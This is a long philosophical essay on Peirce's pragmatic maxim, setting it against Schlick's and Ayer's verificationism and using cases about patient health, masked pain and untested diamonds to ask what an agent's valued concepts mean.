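# Peirce's pragmatic maxim and the meaning of what an agent values

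## The maxim and the question about values

The pragmatic maxim is a rule for finding out what a concept means. Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), an American logician and professional scientist, published it in January 1878 in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*, an article for *Popular Science Monthly*. According to the rule, our whole conception of a thing is our conception of those of its effects that might conceivably have a bearing on practice. Peirce applied the rule to hardness, weight, force and reality, but not to the concepts people use to state what they want, which can be just as unclear. Whether it works better for these concepts than its best-known rival, which ties meaning to observation, depends on which differences between states of the world each rule preserves.

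An agent is anything that chooses what to do based on what it wants, such as a nurse. Suppose an agent wants a patient to be healthy, but knows the patient only through a bedside monitor that displays pulse, blood pressure and oxygen. The agent also has a *world model*, which describes the states the world might be in, how they change, and what each would cause the agent to observe. The patient's condition is a *hidden state* in this model because the agent never observes it directly and has to infer it from the monitor. At the start, the model contains only two conditions, healthy and ill, with steady numbers in one and alarming numbers in the other, and nobody has any reason to ask what "healthy" means.

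Then the agent learns some physiology. It finds that most patients with steady numbers have adrenal glands that can raise their output of the hormone cortisol under strain. A few have glands that make only enough for bed rest, and these patients may collapse during an operation. The new model has two states where the old one had one, and the agent framed its goal in terms of the old one. A patient with no reserve of cortisol is healthy if "healthy" always meant having steady numbers, but not if it meant having a body that can withstand an ordinary operation. Someone could also feed the monitor a recording of last week's readings. If "healthy" meant only steady numbers, the recording would give the agent what it wants just as surely as medicine would, which is hard to believe of anyone who wanted the patient to be healthy.

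The agent cannot leave the matter open, as a lexicographer could, because it has to decide whether to give cortisol before the operation. To decide, it must rank the outcomes, so it must know which of them contain a healthy patient. "Healthy" is a *valued concept*, one that appears in the statement of what an agent wants. Before the agent can carry such a concept over into a new world model, by any method, it needs some account of what the concept committed it to in the old one.

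### Three grades of clearness

Peirce took a degree in chemistry and spent thirty-two years with the United States Coast and Geodetic Survey, where he measured the earth's gravity with pendulums, often of his own design. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce* treats this lifelong practice of science as perhaps the most important fact to keep in mind when reading him on clearness. But he began by complaining that logic textbooks had spent nearly two centuries copying out a distinction between "clear" and "distinct" ideas that goes back to Descartes and Leibniz.

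Logic textbooks call an idea clear if a person will always recognize it and never mistake it for another, and distinct if the person can define it precisely in abstract terms. Peirce thought that hardly anyone could meet the first standard, and that by clearness the logicians really meant only familiarity, a feeling of mastery that may be quite mistaken. He accepted familiarity and definition as the first two grades of clearness but denied that they were enough. He wrote that "Nothing new can ever be learned by analyzing definitions," although definitions are useful for putting our existing beliefs in order.

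Albert Atkin, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce*, illustrates the three grades of clearness with vinegar. Someone who picks the right bottle in the kitchen has the first. Someone who can define vinegar as dilute acetic acid, sharp to the taste, has the second. Someone with the third can list conditional statements about what to expect from vinegar, for instance that litmus paper will turn red if dipped into it. The agent at the bedside had, or thought it had, the first grade of clearness about health, because it judged from the monitor whether a patient was healthy. A dictionary would supply the second, perhaps "free of disease and in sound working order", but this would help only if the agent already knew whether a gland with no reserve is in sound working order.

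Peirce gave his maxim as the rule for reaching the third grade of clearness: "Consider what effects, that might conceivably have practical bearings ..."

Weight, one of Peirce's own examples, is an easy case. To call a body heavy, Peirce wrote, "means simply that, in the absence of opposing force, it will fall." A book on a shelf is heavy although it is not falling, because the shelf opposes it; take the shelf away and down it comes. One may fairly ask what further facts account for gravity, but the answer would be a discovery in physics and would add nothing to what we mean by the word. The content of "heavy" is thus a statement about what will happen under a condition. "Healthy" goes easily into the same mould: if the surgeon operates, the patient's blood pressure will hold. (What becomes of such statements when the condition never comes about, as with a diamond that nobody ever presses,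 is a difficulty that Peirce raised himself.)

The maxim's wording is not entirely clear. Zhu (2024), in *Peirce's philosophy of language*, breaks it into three claims: that our conception of an object is exactly our conception of its effects, that we conceive the object to have those effects, and that the effects might conceivably bear on practice. Zhu then asks whether the meaning includes effects that we conceive wrongly. For example, some people believe that the edible nests of swiftlets promote health, which raises the question of whether promoting health is part of what they mean by "swiftlet's nest".

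Suppose an agent values health and believes that healthy people never run a fever after a vaccination, then learns that they often do. We would naturally call this a correction of its beliefs about health. If every effect that the agent ascribes to health belongs to its concept of health, the correction also changes the concept, and with it the goal. The agent could then hardly learn anything about what it wants without coming to want something slightly different. Peirce's 1878 maxim does not settle whether every such effect belongs to the concept. He did remark that a physicist has further specifications in mind of how a heavy body will fall, which suggests he accepted that people could share a word while their conceptions differed somewhat in detail. This still leaves open which details an agent may revise while keeping its goal.

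### The verificationist rival

Verificationism is the view that the meaning of a factual statement lies in the observations that would count for or against it. Moritz Schlick, who founded the Vienna Circle, the group from which logical positivism grew, wrote in *Meaning and verification* (1936) that "the meaning of a proposition is the method of its verification." He required only that verification be possible, in the sense that a speaker can describe it without breaking the rules of the language. A statement about the far side of the moon is meaningful because one can describe what a person there would see or touch, and it would still be meaningful if the laws of nature ruled out the journey. *Language, Truth, and Logic* made A. J. Ayer the leading English representative of logical positivism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer*. Ayer held that a sentence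 has factual significance for a person only if that person knows which observations would lead him to accept it as true or reject it as false. He did not demand conclusive proof, only that some possible experience be relevant to whether the sentence is true.

Ayer's criterion is mainly a test of whether a sentence has any factual meaning. Nobody doubts that "the patient is healthy" has a meaning, but the agent needs to know what it means. Schlick's formula is more useful for this. If the meaning of a statement is the method of its verification, then two statements with the same method of verification have the same meaning, however different they look.

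Philosophers have often equated this view with Peirce's, and understandably so. Alston (1955), in *Pragmatism and the Verifiability Theory of Meaning*, notes that some had come to regard the maxim as an early and rather crude version of verificationism, and he grants that much in Peirce's writing encourages this reading. On the same page as the maxim, Peirce wrote, "Our idea of anything is our idea of its sensible effects." He also used his rule much as the Viennese used theirs, to get rid of metaphysical disputes that make no difference to experience. Schlick saw no serious divergence between the Viennese position and pragmatism as the American philosopher C. I. Lewis understood it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peirce's conception of meaning implies that two theories with exactly the same empirical content have the same meaning.

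If this last claim is right, and "empirical content" covers everything any observation could reveal, then the maxim makes no distinctions that Schlick's formula doesn't also make. There would be little left to ask about health or any other valued concept.

However, the equation leaves out the phrase *practical bearings*, which the maxim of 1878 applies to effects and a verificationist does not need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatism* (2008) takes the phrase to mean that the effects have implications for what we will or should do. For example, someone who wants to break a window by throwing an object through it needs the object to be hard. According to the encyclopedia article *Verifiability Principle*, pragmatists treat the meaning of a sentence as relative to human interests and purposes, while the verifiability principle does not. A *purpose* is what an agent wants on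 a given occasion. Where precision matters, it can be represented by a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a score. So the maxim seems to add purposes to the verifiability principle, but it is an open question whether they ever separate two states of affairs that observation alone would not.

Both schools also had opinions about ethics that could lead a reader to dismiss their doctrines as useless for thinking about values. Ayer held that moral utterances state nothing and, as the anthology *Logical Positivism* summarizes him, only express our feelings and evoke similar feelings in others. According to Atkin in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peirce thought that his pragmatism had no real contribution to make to practical ethics.

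That confuses the thing valued with what it means to call that thing good. Ayer's view concerns the word "good". Even if he was right that "it is good that the patient is healthy" only expresses a feeling, "the patient is healthy" is still a statement of fact, and a nurse who agreed with him about ethics would still have to find out about the adrenal glands. The line is not sharp, since calling a body healthy arguably expresses some approval of it. But the agent's problem with the monitor arose from a discovery about glands, and it would be the same whatever "good" meant.

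### Preserving a distinction

Comparing the two doctrines requires a way to say that one criterion of meaning distinguishes more hypotheses than another. Four hypotheses about the patient in the bed can illustrate this. Under *Sound*, the glands work and have reserves. Under *No reserve*, they work but cannot do more. Under *Shock*, the patient is already collapsing. Under *Essence*, the glands are as in *Sound*, and the patient also has a vital essence that has no effect on anything.

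Each hypothesis yields two kinds of forecast. A *passive prediction* is a forecast of what the agent will observe if it does not interfere. An *action-conditional prediction* is a forecast of what it would observe if somebody took a stated action, in this case an operation.

| Hypothesis | Readings if nobody interferes | Readings if a surgeon operates |
|---|---|---|
| *Sound* | steady | steady |
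| *No reserve* | steady | collapse |
| *Shock* | falling | collapse |
| *Essence* | steady | steady |

A criterion of meaning C assigns each hypothesis h a *content* C(h), which is what h amounts to as a claim about the world. C *preserves the distinction* between h and h′ exactly when C(h) ≠ C(h′). If content is the passive prediction alone, *Shock* has its own content and the other three hypotheses share one. If content is the whole row of the table, *No reserve* also has its own content, and only *Sound* and *Essence* still share one.

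One criterion, C, preserves more distinctions than another, D, when its groups subdivide D's. In symbols, C(h) = C(h′) always implies D(h) = D(h′), while for at least one pair D assigns the same content to both members and C does not. Having more groups is not enough, because a criterion based on the colour of the monitor's casing and not on the glands could have any number of groups and still put *Sound* and *No reserve* in the same one. If a second criterion separates those two but not cases that differ only in the casing's colour, neither criterion preserves more distinctions than the other.

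The whole row preserves every distinction that the passive column does, because doing nothing is one of the agent's possible actions, so two rows that agree everywhere also agree in that column. Verificationists can use the whole row too, since their tests include acting as well as observing. Schlick's observer behind the moon touches things as well as looking at them, and scratching a stone to see whether it is hard is a method of verification. Peirce's maxim, meanwhile, may preserve fewer distinctions than the row, because a purpose can erase some of them. If no operation is planned and a nurse has only to keep a patient comfortable until morning, she may do exactly the same for a patient with no reserve as for a sound one, though the two differ a great deal for a surgeon's purposes. How many distinctions the maxim preserves therefore depends on whose purposes one counts.

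Preserving more distinctions is not always better, because a criterion that gave new content to every change of wording would preserve the most and be useless. Peirce wanted his rule to remove distinctions. To him, whether a force *is* an acceleration or *causes* one was only a question of propriety of language, like the difference between the French "Il fait froid" and the English "It is cold." He would have treated the vital essence the same way, and an agent that paid to secure it for the patient would be wasting money. A criterion fit for valued concepts has to distinguish *Sound* from *No reserve* and discard *Essence*.

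Peirce knew that people can love a meaningless idea. Early in the article, he describes a man who cherishes a vague idea for years, one "too meaningless to be positively false", and gives it his strength and his life, then wakes one morning to find it gone. Peirce says he had known such a man.

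## From habits of action to sensible effects

Peirce's argument that such an idea is empty begins with an example. He takes out his purse to pay a horse-car fare and finds a five-cent nickel and five coppers. While his hand is on its way, he decides which to use. He admits that "doubt" and "belief" are grand words for so small a matter, but he thinks every inquiry follows the same pattern. Something leaves us unsure how to act, and we think until we are sure again. Even a bored man in a railway station, comparing trains he never expects to take, is working out how he would act if he had to choose one.

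From there the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The only function of thought is to produce belief.
2. A belief is in essence a habit, a rule for how to act.
3. Habits differ only in how they would lead us to act, in any circumstances that might possibly arise.
4. Perception prompts every action, and the purpose of every action is to produce some sensible result.
5. So our idea of a thing is our idea of its sensible effects.

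Peirce acknowledges that thinking does things besides produce belief, such as amuse people, though he criticizes those who think only for amusement. He treats anything in a thought that doesn't help to produce belief as an accretion, not part of the thought. Suppose one nurse pictures a patient's adrenal glands as two small lamps and another remembers a diagram. If both would treat the patient the same way in every circumstance, they hold the same belief, just as a tune played in a different key is the same tune.

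The premise about habits matters most for valued concepts, because Peirce counts improbable circumstances along with likely ones. Two nurses may act alike all night while one believes *No reserve* and the other believes *Sound*. Only the first would reach for the cortisol if a surgeon turned up, so their beliefs are different. This conclusion follows from conduct alone, without any premise about what anyone wants to see, hear or feel.

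Peirce introduces the restriction to sensible effects when he claims that "every purpose of action is to produce some sensible result". He states this in half a sentence and doesn't defend it.

### Wine and blood

Peirce applies the argument to transubstantiation, the Catholic doctrine that the bread and wine of the Mass literally become flesh and blood while keeping all their sensible qualities. Protestant churches generally take this change figuratively. According to Peirce, a belief about wine is either that some particular thing is wine or that wine has certain properties. Either belief is a note to ourselves about how to act towards whatever we take for wine. We act in response to what we perceive and to produce some sensible result, so our action concerns only what affects the senses, and so do the habit, the belief and the conception. Peirce therefore calls it "senseless jargon" to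 say that something has every sensible character of wine but is really blood. If Catholics and Protestants agree about all the sensible effects, "here and hereafter", they only imagine that they disagree.

Peirce drops the subject there and says he doesn't care to anticipate the theologian's reply. One reply is that Catholics act differently from Protestants. Jackman points out in *James's Pragmatic Maxim and the "Elasticity" of Meaning* that Catholics keep the leftover wafers in a tabernacle instead of throwing them away, and bow to the altar when they enter the church. By Peirce's own account of belief and habit, the two groups therefore hold different beliefs, and only the premise about purposes can reduce these to one.

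It can do so only through a claim about why people bow. If they bow for the sake of something they will feel, in this life or the next, then they do disagree with the Protestants about sensible effects, and Peirce's verdict doesn't apply to them. If they bow because of what they believe is in the tabernacle, whether or not anyone ever feels anything as a result, then Peirce has to deny that they have the purpose they seem to have. William James, the psychologist and philosopher who made his friend Peirce's "pragmatism" famous, drew the opposite conclusion from the same example. He thought the doctrine has momentous pragmatic value for a believer who feeds on "the very substance of divinity".

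### Alston's two readings

Alston found this gap between conduct and sensation running all through Peirce's statements of the maxim. He separated two ways of spelling out a statement of the form "x is P":

- (A) If you do m to x, you will experience n.
- (B) If you want r, you ought to do s to x.

He calls the reading of the maxim that uses (A) *experimentalist* and the reading that uses (B) *practicalist*. His example is "This is a bell." On the experimentalist reading, this means, in part, that if you strike the thing, you will hear a ringing sound. On the practicalist reading, it means that if you want to hear a ringing sound, you ought to strike it. An experimentalist takes believing that something is a bell to be expecting certain sensations, while a practicalist takes it to be a disposition to act in certain ways given certain motives.

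In a 1903 lecture, Peirce himself came close to (B). He said that a theoretical judgment gets whatever meaning it has from its tendency to enforce a practical maxim, a conditional sentence that ends in a command. In *The Pragmatist Maxim and the Proof of Pragmatism* (2005), Hookway constructs one for hardness: if you want to make a table to hold lots of heavy, sharp objects, use this piece of wood.

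Every statement of type (A) converts into one of type (B) when the experience n replaces the result r and m replaces s. For example, "if you strike this, you will hear ringing" becomes "if you want to hear ringing, you ought to strike this". This "ought" has to be weak, meaning only that striking will serve this purpose, since striking the bell may also wake the baby. The reverse substitution converts (B) into (A), as long as the result is something the agent will experience. Alston denies that it always is. He says that some dispositions to act have no matching sensory expectation, but he gives no example.

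He does argue that the practicalist reading is the more fundamental one in Peirce. In the 1878 article, Peirce goes from belief to habit to conduct and only then to the senses. In a 1908 fragment, Peirce again derives a concept's content from its bearing on conduct. Late in life, he also concluded that a person's understanding of a sign finally consists in a habit or a change of habit, not an expectation of sensations.

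On Alston's account, then, the experimentalist reading comes from adding a theory of motivation, according to which every deliberate action aims at some sensory experience. He calls this theory doubtful at best and thinks anyone defending Peirce here will need better support for it than it has had so far. With a more liberal theory of motivation, he says, pragmatism no longer looks much like verificationism.

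Alston may be a little hard on Peirce, because "sensible result" is ambiguous. Alston takes it to mean a sensation, but it could also mean a change in the world that somebody could sense, such as a mended window. It is far more plausible that people always aim at something of this second kind, though whether even this weaker premise is true depends on what people can want.

### Two purposes

A dying father wants his nine-year-old daughter to have enough to live on after his death, and he is thinking of putting his savings into a certain fund. Under the hypothesis *Lasting*, the fund will pay out for as long as she needs it. Under the hypothesis *Doomed*, it will collapse the year after he dies, in a crash of which there is no sign yet. If *Lasting* is true, so is this statement of type (B): if he wants his daughter to have enough to live on after his death, he ought to use this fund. The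 swap turns that statement into the prediction that if he uses the fund, he will experience his daughter having enough to live on after his death, which is false however good the fund is, because he will be dead.

The father will experience relief from worry, but that is probably not all he wants. If it were, a pill that made him feel certain about the fund would be just as good as a fund that lasted, and it would cost less. Few fathers would settle for the pill. The recording of last week's readings on the patient's monitor raises the same problem.

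A better reply is that somebody other than the agent could sense the result. The father won't see it, but his daughter will find the rent paid. Verificationists can accept this, since Schlick never required the speaker to be the observer. So the father's case refutes the claim that people aim only at their own sensations, but not the weaker premise that they aim at something somebody could sense.

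The second case is harder for Peirce. A hospital can use an old anaesthetic, under which patients certainly feel nothing, or a cheaper new one. If *Numb* is true, patients feel nothing with the new drug either. If *Masked* is true, they are in agony for the whole operation, but the drug stops all movement and bodily signs of distress, leaves no memory, and keeps the pain from registering on any instrument anyone could build. Probably no real drug could do this, because pain in a living body presumably involves something measurable in the brain, but the case is still a fair one because Peirce's rule covers whatever is conceivable.

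If *Masked* is true, an anaesthetist who wants her patients not to suffer ought to use the old drug. If *Numb* is true, either drug will do. The practicalist reading therefore gives the two hypotheses different contents. The experimentalist reading does not, because the advice can't be converted into a prediction about what "you will experience". The anaesthetist will see the same still patient, the same readings and the same recovery whichever drug she uses. Replacing "you" with "somebody" doesn't help, since everybody else will see the same things too.

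The patient does feel the pain, and a defender of Peirce could save the conversion by counting that as an experience. But the verificationist needed observations for testing, and this pain could never serve as the result of a test, because the patient can't report it while it lasts or remember it afterwards. Counting it means giving up the idea that meaning lies in what would settle a question.

How much an agent can distinguish thus depends on what Peirce allows it to aim at. *Sound* and *Essence*, the two hypotheses about the patient that differ only in a vital essence with no effects, make a useful third pair:

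| What agents can aim at | *Lasting* and *Doomed* | *Numb* and *Masked* | *Sound* and *Essence* |
|---|---|---|---|
| their own sensations | same content | same content | same content |
| results somebody could observe | different | same content | same content |
| any state of affairs | different | different | different |

Peirce would presumably be happy with the middle row, but someone who thinks that undetectable pain matters won't be. Most people who believed *Masked* would surely pay something to avoid the new drug for their own operation tomorrow. Perhaps that is only because they imagine remembering the agony afterwards, but the preference seems to remain when one takes care to leave the memory out.

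The bottom row has its own problem. If people can aim at anything, someone can aim at giving a patient a vital essence, and then "if you want the patient to have an essence, give him this potion" separates *Essence* from *Sound*. It is also a poor explanation of what an essence is, because nobody can understand the wish without already understanding the word. "If you want to hear ringing, strike this" avoids this problem because people know what ringing is from hearing it. The premise about purposes at least ensured that every explanation ended in something people know through their senses. Alston's more liberal theory would need another way to ensure this, and he doesn't supply one.

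### What can bear on conduct

In *What Pragmatism Is*, Peirce (1905) wrote that the meaning of a word lies entirely in its conceivable bearing on the conduct of life. He thought it obvious that "nothing that might not result from experiment can have any direct bearing upon conduct". It follows that a complete list of the experimental phenomena that a concept implies is a complete definition of it. This argument doesn't mention sensation as a purpose.

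Further on, Peirce gives something like a reason. The meaning of a proposition should be the form of it that a person can use to control his own conduct, in every situation and "to every purpose". A person can control only his future conduct, so the meaning has to concern the future. It also has to consist of experimental phenomena, which are facts that a certain kind of action will have a certain kind of result, because "experimental results are the only results that can affect human conduct".

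Alston thinks this argument repeats the one from 1878. He reads it as a claim that people act only to bring about results they could experience. This fits Peirce's statement in the 1905 paper that whenever a man acts with a purpose, he acts under a belief in some experimental phenomenon. But Peirce also considers an idea that comes to influence a man more than it used to, even though the idea itself hasn't changed. He says this happens only because some experience equivalent to an experiment has brought its truth home to the man. That sounds like a claim about evidence. People may want all sorts of things, but a hypothesis can change what they do only if experience gives them some reason to believe it.

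As a claim about motives, the 1905 premise implies that the anaesthetist can't be trying to spare her patients undetectable pain. But if she believed *Masked* and paid for the old drug, she would be trying to do that, and it would take a strong psychological theory to show that she secretly wanted something else.

The evidential version is more plausible, but its conclusion doesn't follow. According to it, she can want to prevent undetectable pain, but the possibility that the new drug causes such pain can't affect what she does, because no experiment will ever tell her that it does. Let p be the probability she gives to *Masked*, u what it is worth to her to spare a patient that agony, and c the extra cost of the old drug. She should use the old drug whenever p × u > c. If it costs $10 more per operation and she would pay $10,000 to prevent the agony, she should use it as long as p is above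 one in a thousand. No experiment can shift the odds between *Masked* and *Numb*, since they agree about every experiment. But what she ought to do depends on how large p is, whether or not anything could change it.

A follower of Peirce will ask where p comes from, if not from experience. It can come from experience of other cases. Suppose that patients on a low dose of the new drug can still talk, and say that it hurts. As the dose goes up, they lose first speech, then movement, then memory, and finally every measurable sign of distress. The pain may continue, or it may stop at exactly the dose at which the last sign of it disappears. No test could distinguish these possibilities, but the second requires a coincidence, so the anaesthetist seems to have some reason to doubt it. She has learned something from low doses about whether patients feel pain at high ones, even though the answer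 makes no experimental difference there.

Wilson (2015), in *Pragmatism and Truth*, reaches a similar conclusion about Bertrand Russell's hypothesis that the world began five minutes ago, complete with fossils and false memories. Nothing in the world could confirm or refute this hypothesis, but Wilson thinks it can still have meaning under Peirce's principle because it might affect our actions. For instance, a judge who believed it would have to release every prisoner, since nobody had committed the crimes. Wilson sees a drawback in that Peirce's principle seems less able than verificationism to explain why the hypothesis is absurd.

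He also discusses facts whose evidence is permanently lost, such as whether Tutankhamun sneezed the day before he died. Peirce identified the truth with the opinion that investigators would finally agree on, which seems to leave no truth about the sneeze. One reply, which Wilson credits to Hookway, is that when all the evidence has vanished, it can't be rational to assert that the event never happened. The question is undecidable, which doesn't mean the answer is no. On this view, it would be irrational for the anaesthetist to set p to zero for the new drug merely because nobody could ever detect the pain.

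### James's revision

James had already linked conduct to experience in another way. According to the profile *William James*, he first stated the pragmatic method in print in *Philosophical Conceptions and Practical Results* (1898), where he said that one can always bring the effective meaning of a philosophical proposition down to "some particular consequence". He accepted that the final test of what a truth means is the conduct it dictates or inspires. But he held that a truth inspires conduct because it first foretells some turn in our experience that will call for that conduct.

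This requires only that a difference in what to do rest on a difference in what to expect. Unlike the premise about purposes, it doesn't require anybody to want sensations. The case of the dying father is no problem if "our experience" includes his daughter's. The anaesthetist's case remains a problem unless the silent patient's pain counts as a turn in our experience.

James's treatment of the Mass doesn't fit his rule very well. He insisted that the sensible properties of the wafer don't change, yet claimed that the doctrine makes a tremendous difference. Jackman remarks that James, unhelpfully, never says what the difference is. It most likely lies in what believers do. When James states the maxim in full, he lists both the sensations to expect from an object and the reactions to prepare, and Jackman thinks James often treats the reactions as more important. So James wrote as if conduct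 alone could make a difference to meaning, but he also gave a reason why it never has to.

It is also unclear whether "conduct" means what people do or what they should do. Jackman's example is someone who believes that eating meat is always wrong but eats it when it looks really tasty. If the content of a belief were simply the behaviour it leads to, this person's belief would be that one shouldn't eat meat unless it looks really tasty. James moved back and forth between the two meanings. Schema (B) avoids the problem because it contains an "ought". A tired nurse who forgets the cortisol still has the same concept of health as her colleagues, but she has failed to do what she ought to have done, given that concept and her wish to keep the patient healthy.

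In a text of 1906, Peirce described a practical maxim as a rule for attaining a definite purpose, and said that James had changed the doctrine by bringing in an experiment together with its result. He conceded that the distinction seemed like splitting hairs, but said that all thought finds its ultimate interpretation in effort on his version and in feeling on James's. The complaint is surprising because Peirce had himself written in 1878 that our idea of anything is our idea of its sensible effects.

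### Sixty-one formulations

The complaint comes from Schmidt's *Peirce's Maxim of Pragmatism* (2020), which collects the 1878 wording, thirteen variants of it and forty-seven restatements in chronological order. Schmidt concludes that for Peirce the meaning of a concept lies in the deliberate, self-controlled conduct of the people who use it, not in the law-governed behaviour of its object. The conditionals that express that meaning should take the form "If result R is intended under conditions C, perform act A." This is Alston's schema (B) with the conditions spelled out.

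Some of the strongest evidence comes from 1907, when Peirce wrote that experiences are too external to the mind to be meanings. He also argued that an experience and the act of expecting it are each single events, and that no collection of single things can make up the meaning of a general concept. A habit can, because it is general. In one variant of the maxim from that year, he replaced our conception of the effects with the general mental habit of producing them.

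Schmidt says himself that choosing the sixty-one passages took some scholarly judgment, and several of them seem to favor a verificationist reading over his own. In 1903 Peirce wrote that a word has no meaning beyond what it can add to our expectations about future experience. Schmidt lists half a dozen others that may suit a verificationist, including both of the 1905 passages about experiment. He says that a habit of the form he describes will never conflict with future experience if and only if the matching prediction is true, namely that if one performed A under conditions C, R would occur. For this reason he calls the verificationist reading "not incorrect, but incomplete".

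This link between the two readings holds only where the results can be observed. The habit of using the old drug to spare patients agony, for example, matches the prediction that switching to the old drug would spare them agony. If *Numb* is true, that prediction is false, because the patients were never in agony. Yet no future experience will ever conflict with the habit. So on Schmidt's own account of meaning, verificationism is worse than incomplete in this case, because it leaves out the only difference there is.

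One passage in Schmidt's collection suggests how to admit undetectable pain without admitting vital essences. In 1903 Peirce said that the elements of every concept enter thought at "the gate of perception" and leave it at "the gate of purposive action", and that reason should reject whatever can't pass both. Pain passes the gate of perception because everyone has felt some, whereas no one has perceived a vital essence. The pain in *Masked* is the same thing that people know from a burnt hand, without the usual signs.

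A Catholic might defend the blood in the chalice in the same way, since people have perceived blood and the doctrine of transubstantiation affects conduct. But the chalice lacks everything perception has taught us about blood, such as its colour, its taste and the way it clots, whereas the pain in *Masked* lacks only its outward signs and is still felt. The argument therefore works only if the feeling is part of the concept of pain. In 1905, however, Peirce said that his doctrine leaves out the sensuous element of ideas and keeps their bearing on purposes, so he can hardly appeal to how pain feels in order to admit the concept.

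### Why Peirce wanted a proof

Peirce knew that the step from practical bearings to sensible effects needed more support than he had given it. Hookway points out that the two phrases differ in meaning, so Peirce needs an argument that only sensible effects can have practical bearings. In 1878 he relied on the premise about purposes for this. After 1900 he tried repeatedly to justify the whole doctrine more firmly, and in 1905 he claimed that the great merit of his own version of pragmatism was that it connected more readily with a proof of its truth.

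James never saw the need for a proof of the maxim. He recommended pragmatism for what it could do, such as dissolving disputes about free will. Peirce wrote in a 1907 manuscript that he had plenty of "seductive persuasions" of this kind and two or three "scientific proofs", but that he wanted something as strict as a mathematical proof. He never explained these terms. Hookway, who borrows them, counts the examples in the 1878 article as persuasion. Showing how neatly the maxim deals with weight or transubstantiation gives people confidence in it, but doesn't explain why it is correct.

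Hookway thinks the argument from belief and habit is at best a scientific proof, because it rests on a hypothesis in psychology. Scientists once took atoms to be indivisible and later found that they had parts, and the claim that beliefs are habits of action might also be revised. In 1903 Peirce made a similar criticism of himself. His argument had depended on an impulse to act consistently and to have a definite intention, and he now thought it shallow to found logic on psychology. He also worried that the argument begged the question, since a metaphysician who is told that no habit of action corresponds to his doctrines can answer that beliefs, then, aren't just habits of action.

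According to Hookway, a strict proof would have shown exactly what the maxim means, since Peirce had come to regard the wording of 1878 as a rough approximation. It would also have explained where James went wrong and given metaphysicians a reason to take the maxim seriously. Peirce even hoped to use the maxim in an argument for the reality of God, and he did not want to hold that belief provisionally, as scientists hold their theories.

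Peirce's 1903 attempt to prove the maxim begins with assertion. A man who swears an affidavit makes himself liable to penalties if what he says is false, and Peirce asks whether this explains what it is to understand a proposition. He decides that it doesn't, because asserting a proposition is quite different from understanding it. He also grants that one may doubt whether influencing conduct is all there is to belief. So he turns to reasoning, which he divides into deduction, induction, and abduction (forming hypotheses to explain what we observe). In Hookway's reconstruction, the maxim is correct if it is the right rule for deciding which hypotheses are worth entertaining and doesn't interfere with deduction or induction. Hookway considers every premise of this argument controversial, and thinks Peirce most likely never finished a proof to his own satisfaction.

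Even a complete proof of this kind might not settle what valued concepts mean, because it assumes that propositions are used only in arguments. People also want propositions to be true. *Masked* explains nothing that *Numb* doesn't explain equally well, so someone inquiring into the drug could reasonably ignore it. But the anaesthetist has to decide which drug to use, and if she wants her patients not to suffer, *Masked* describes what she is trying to prevent.

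## Tests that are never carried out

No test could ever detect the pain in *Masked*. Far more often, a test would be easy but nobody carries it out. In any given year, most people don't have an operation, and nobody tries to scratch most diamonds. If "hard" means that other things will not scratch a stone, it is unclear what the word means for a stone that nothing ever touches.

Peirce raised this difficulty himself in 1878. He imagined a diamond that crystallizes inside a cushion of soft cotton and stays there until it burns up, and asked whether it would be false to call that diamond soft. He answered that it would not be false, because there is "absolutely no difference between a hard thing and a soft thing" until someone tests them. He thought the question foolish except in logic, where such questions help to clarify principles.

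Peirce then asked what prevents us from saying that all hard bodies are perfectly soft until something touches them, and that their hardness then increases with the pressure. He answered that only convenience does. Saying this would change how we use the words "hard" and "soft" and arrange the facts in an "exceedingly maladroit" way, but it would not get any fact wrong. He concluded that what would happen in circumstances that never arise is not a question of fact.

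Peirce applied this to free will. Suppose a man is ashamed of something he did and wonders whether he could have resisted the temptation. If we arrange the facts to show that he should blame himself, it is true that he would have done otherwise had he willed to. If we arrange them to show the force of temptation, it is equally true that once he let the temptation work on him, he would have given in however hard he struggled. These answers contradict each other, but Peirce saw no objection to a contradiction in what would follow from a false supposition.

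### An untested gift

A man wants to give his sister a hard stone. The jeweller has a diamond and a glass copy, and the man buys the diamond. His sister packs it in cotton wool and never takes it out, and it burns in a fire at her house.

On Peirce's 1878 view, there is no fact about whether the man gave her a hard stone. The diamond neither satisfied nor disappointed his wish, and the same would be true if the jeweller had cheated him with the glass. On Peirce's 1905 view, the diamond was in fact hard, so the man got what he wanted. With the glass he would not have, even though nobody would ever have found out.

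He may well have wanted only that the stone survive being worn, in which case he would have lost nothing with the glass, since she never wore it. The same account is much less plausible for health, because people want to be healthy all year and not only on the day of an operation.

The difficulty also extends to things that people do test. Semioticon's *Semiosis and the Proof of Pragmaticism* (2023) points out that identifying a diamond by a scratch test assumes that its properties persist over time. Without this assumption, scratching a diamond on Monday shows nothing about it on Tuesday. If there is no fact about untested hardness, there is no fact about whether the diamond is hard on Tuesday unless someone tests it again, and an agent that wants hard stones gets what it wants only while it is scratching them. By the same reasoning, a surgeon who wants her patients to have a reserve of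 cortisol gets what she wants only while she is operating on them.

The 1878 doctrine also fits badly with the argument that leads up to it. According to that argument, the nurse who believes *No reserve* and the nurse who believes *Sound* have different beliefs even on a night when no surgeon comes. But if untested cases are not a question of fact, neither nurse is right that night about what an operation would do. Peirce was therefore distinguishing beliefs more finely than he distinguished the facts that were supposed to make them true.

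Peirce's 1878 doctrine would also be hard for an agent to live by. A surgeon deciding whether to operate today or wait compares what would happen if she did each. She will do only one, so according to the doctrine, at least one side of her comparison will turn out not to have been about any fact.

### Why Peirce changed his mind

Peirce returned to the diamond in *Issues of Pragmaticism* (1905). He still accepted that whether to call it hard was a question of nomenclature, but he now saw an "abominable falsehood" in calling it "merely" that. To name a thing is to classify it, and classifications are true or false. If "hard" names a real kind, it is true or false that the burnt diamond belonged to it.

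This question is part of an old dispute over whether general features such as hardness are real. Nominalists hold that only individual things and events are real, and that we use general words to group them. Scholastic realists, named after the medieval philosophers who held the view, think that some general features are real whatever anybody thinks. In another text of 1905, Peirce wrote that he had gone "too far in the direction of nominalism" about the diamond, and that it is a real fact that the diamond would resist pressure. He called this view extreme scholastic realism. The Peirce scholar Rosa Mayorga thinks it was more extreme than the realism of the medieval philosopher Duns Scotus, who in her view counted as real only what did happen, not what would happen.

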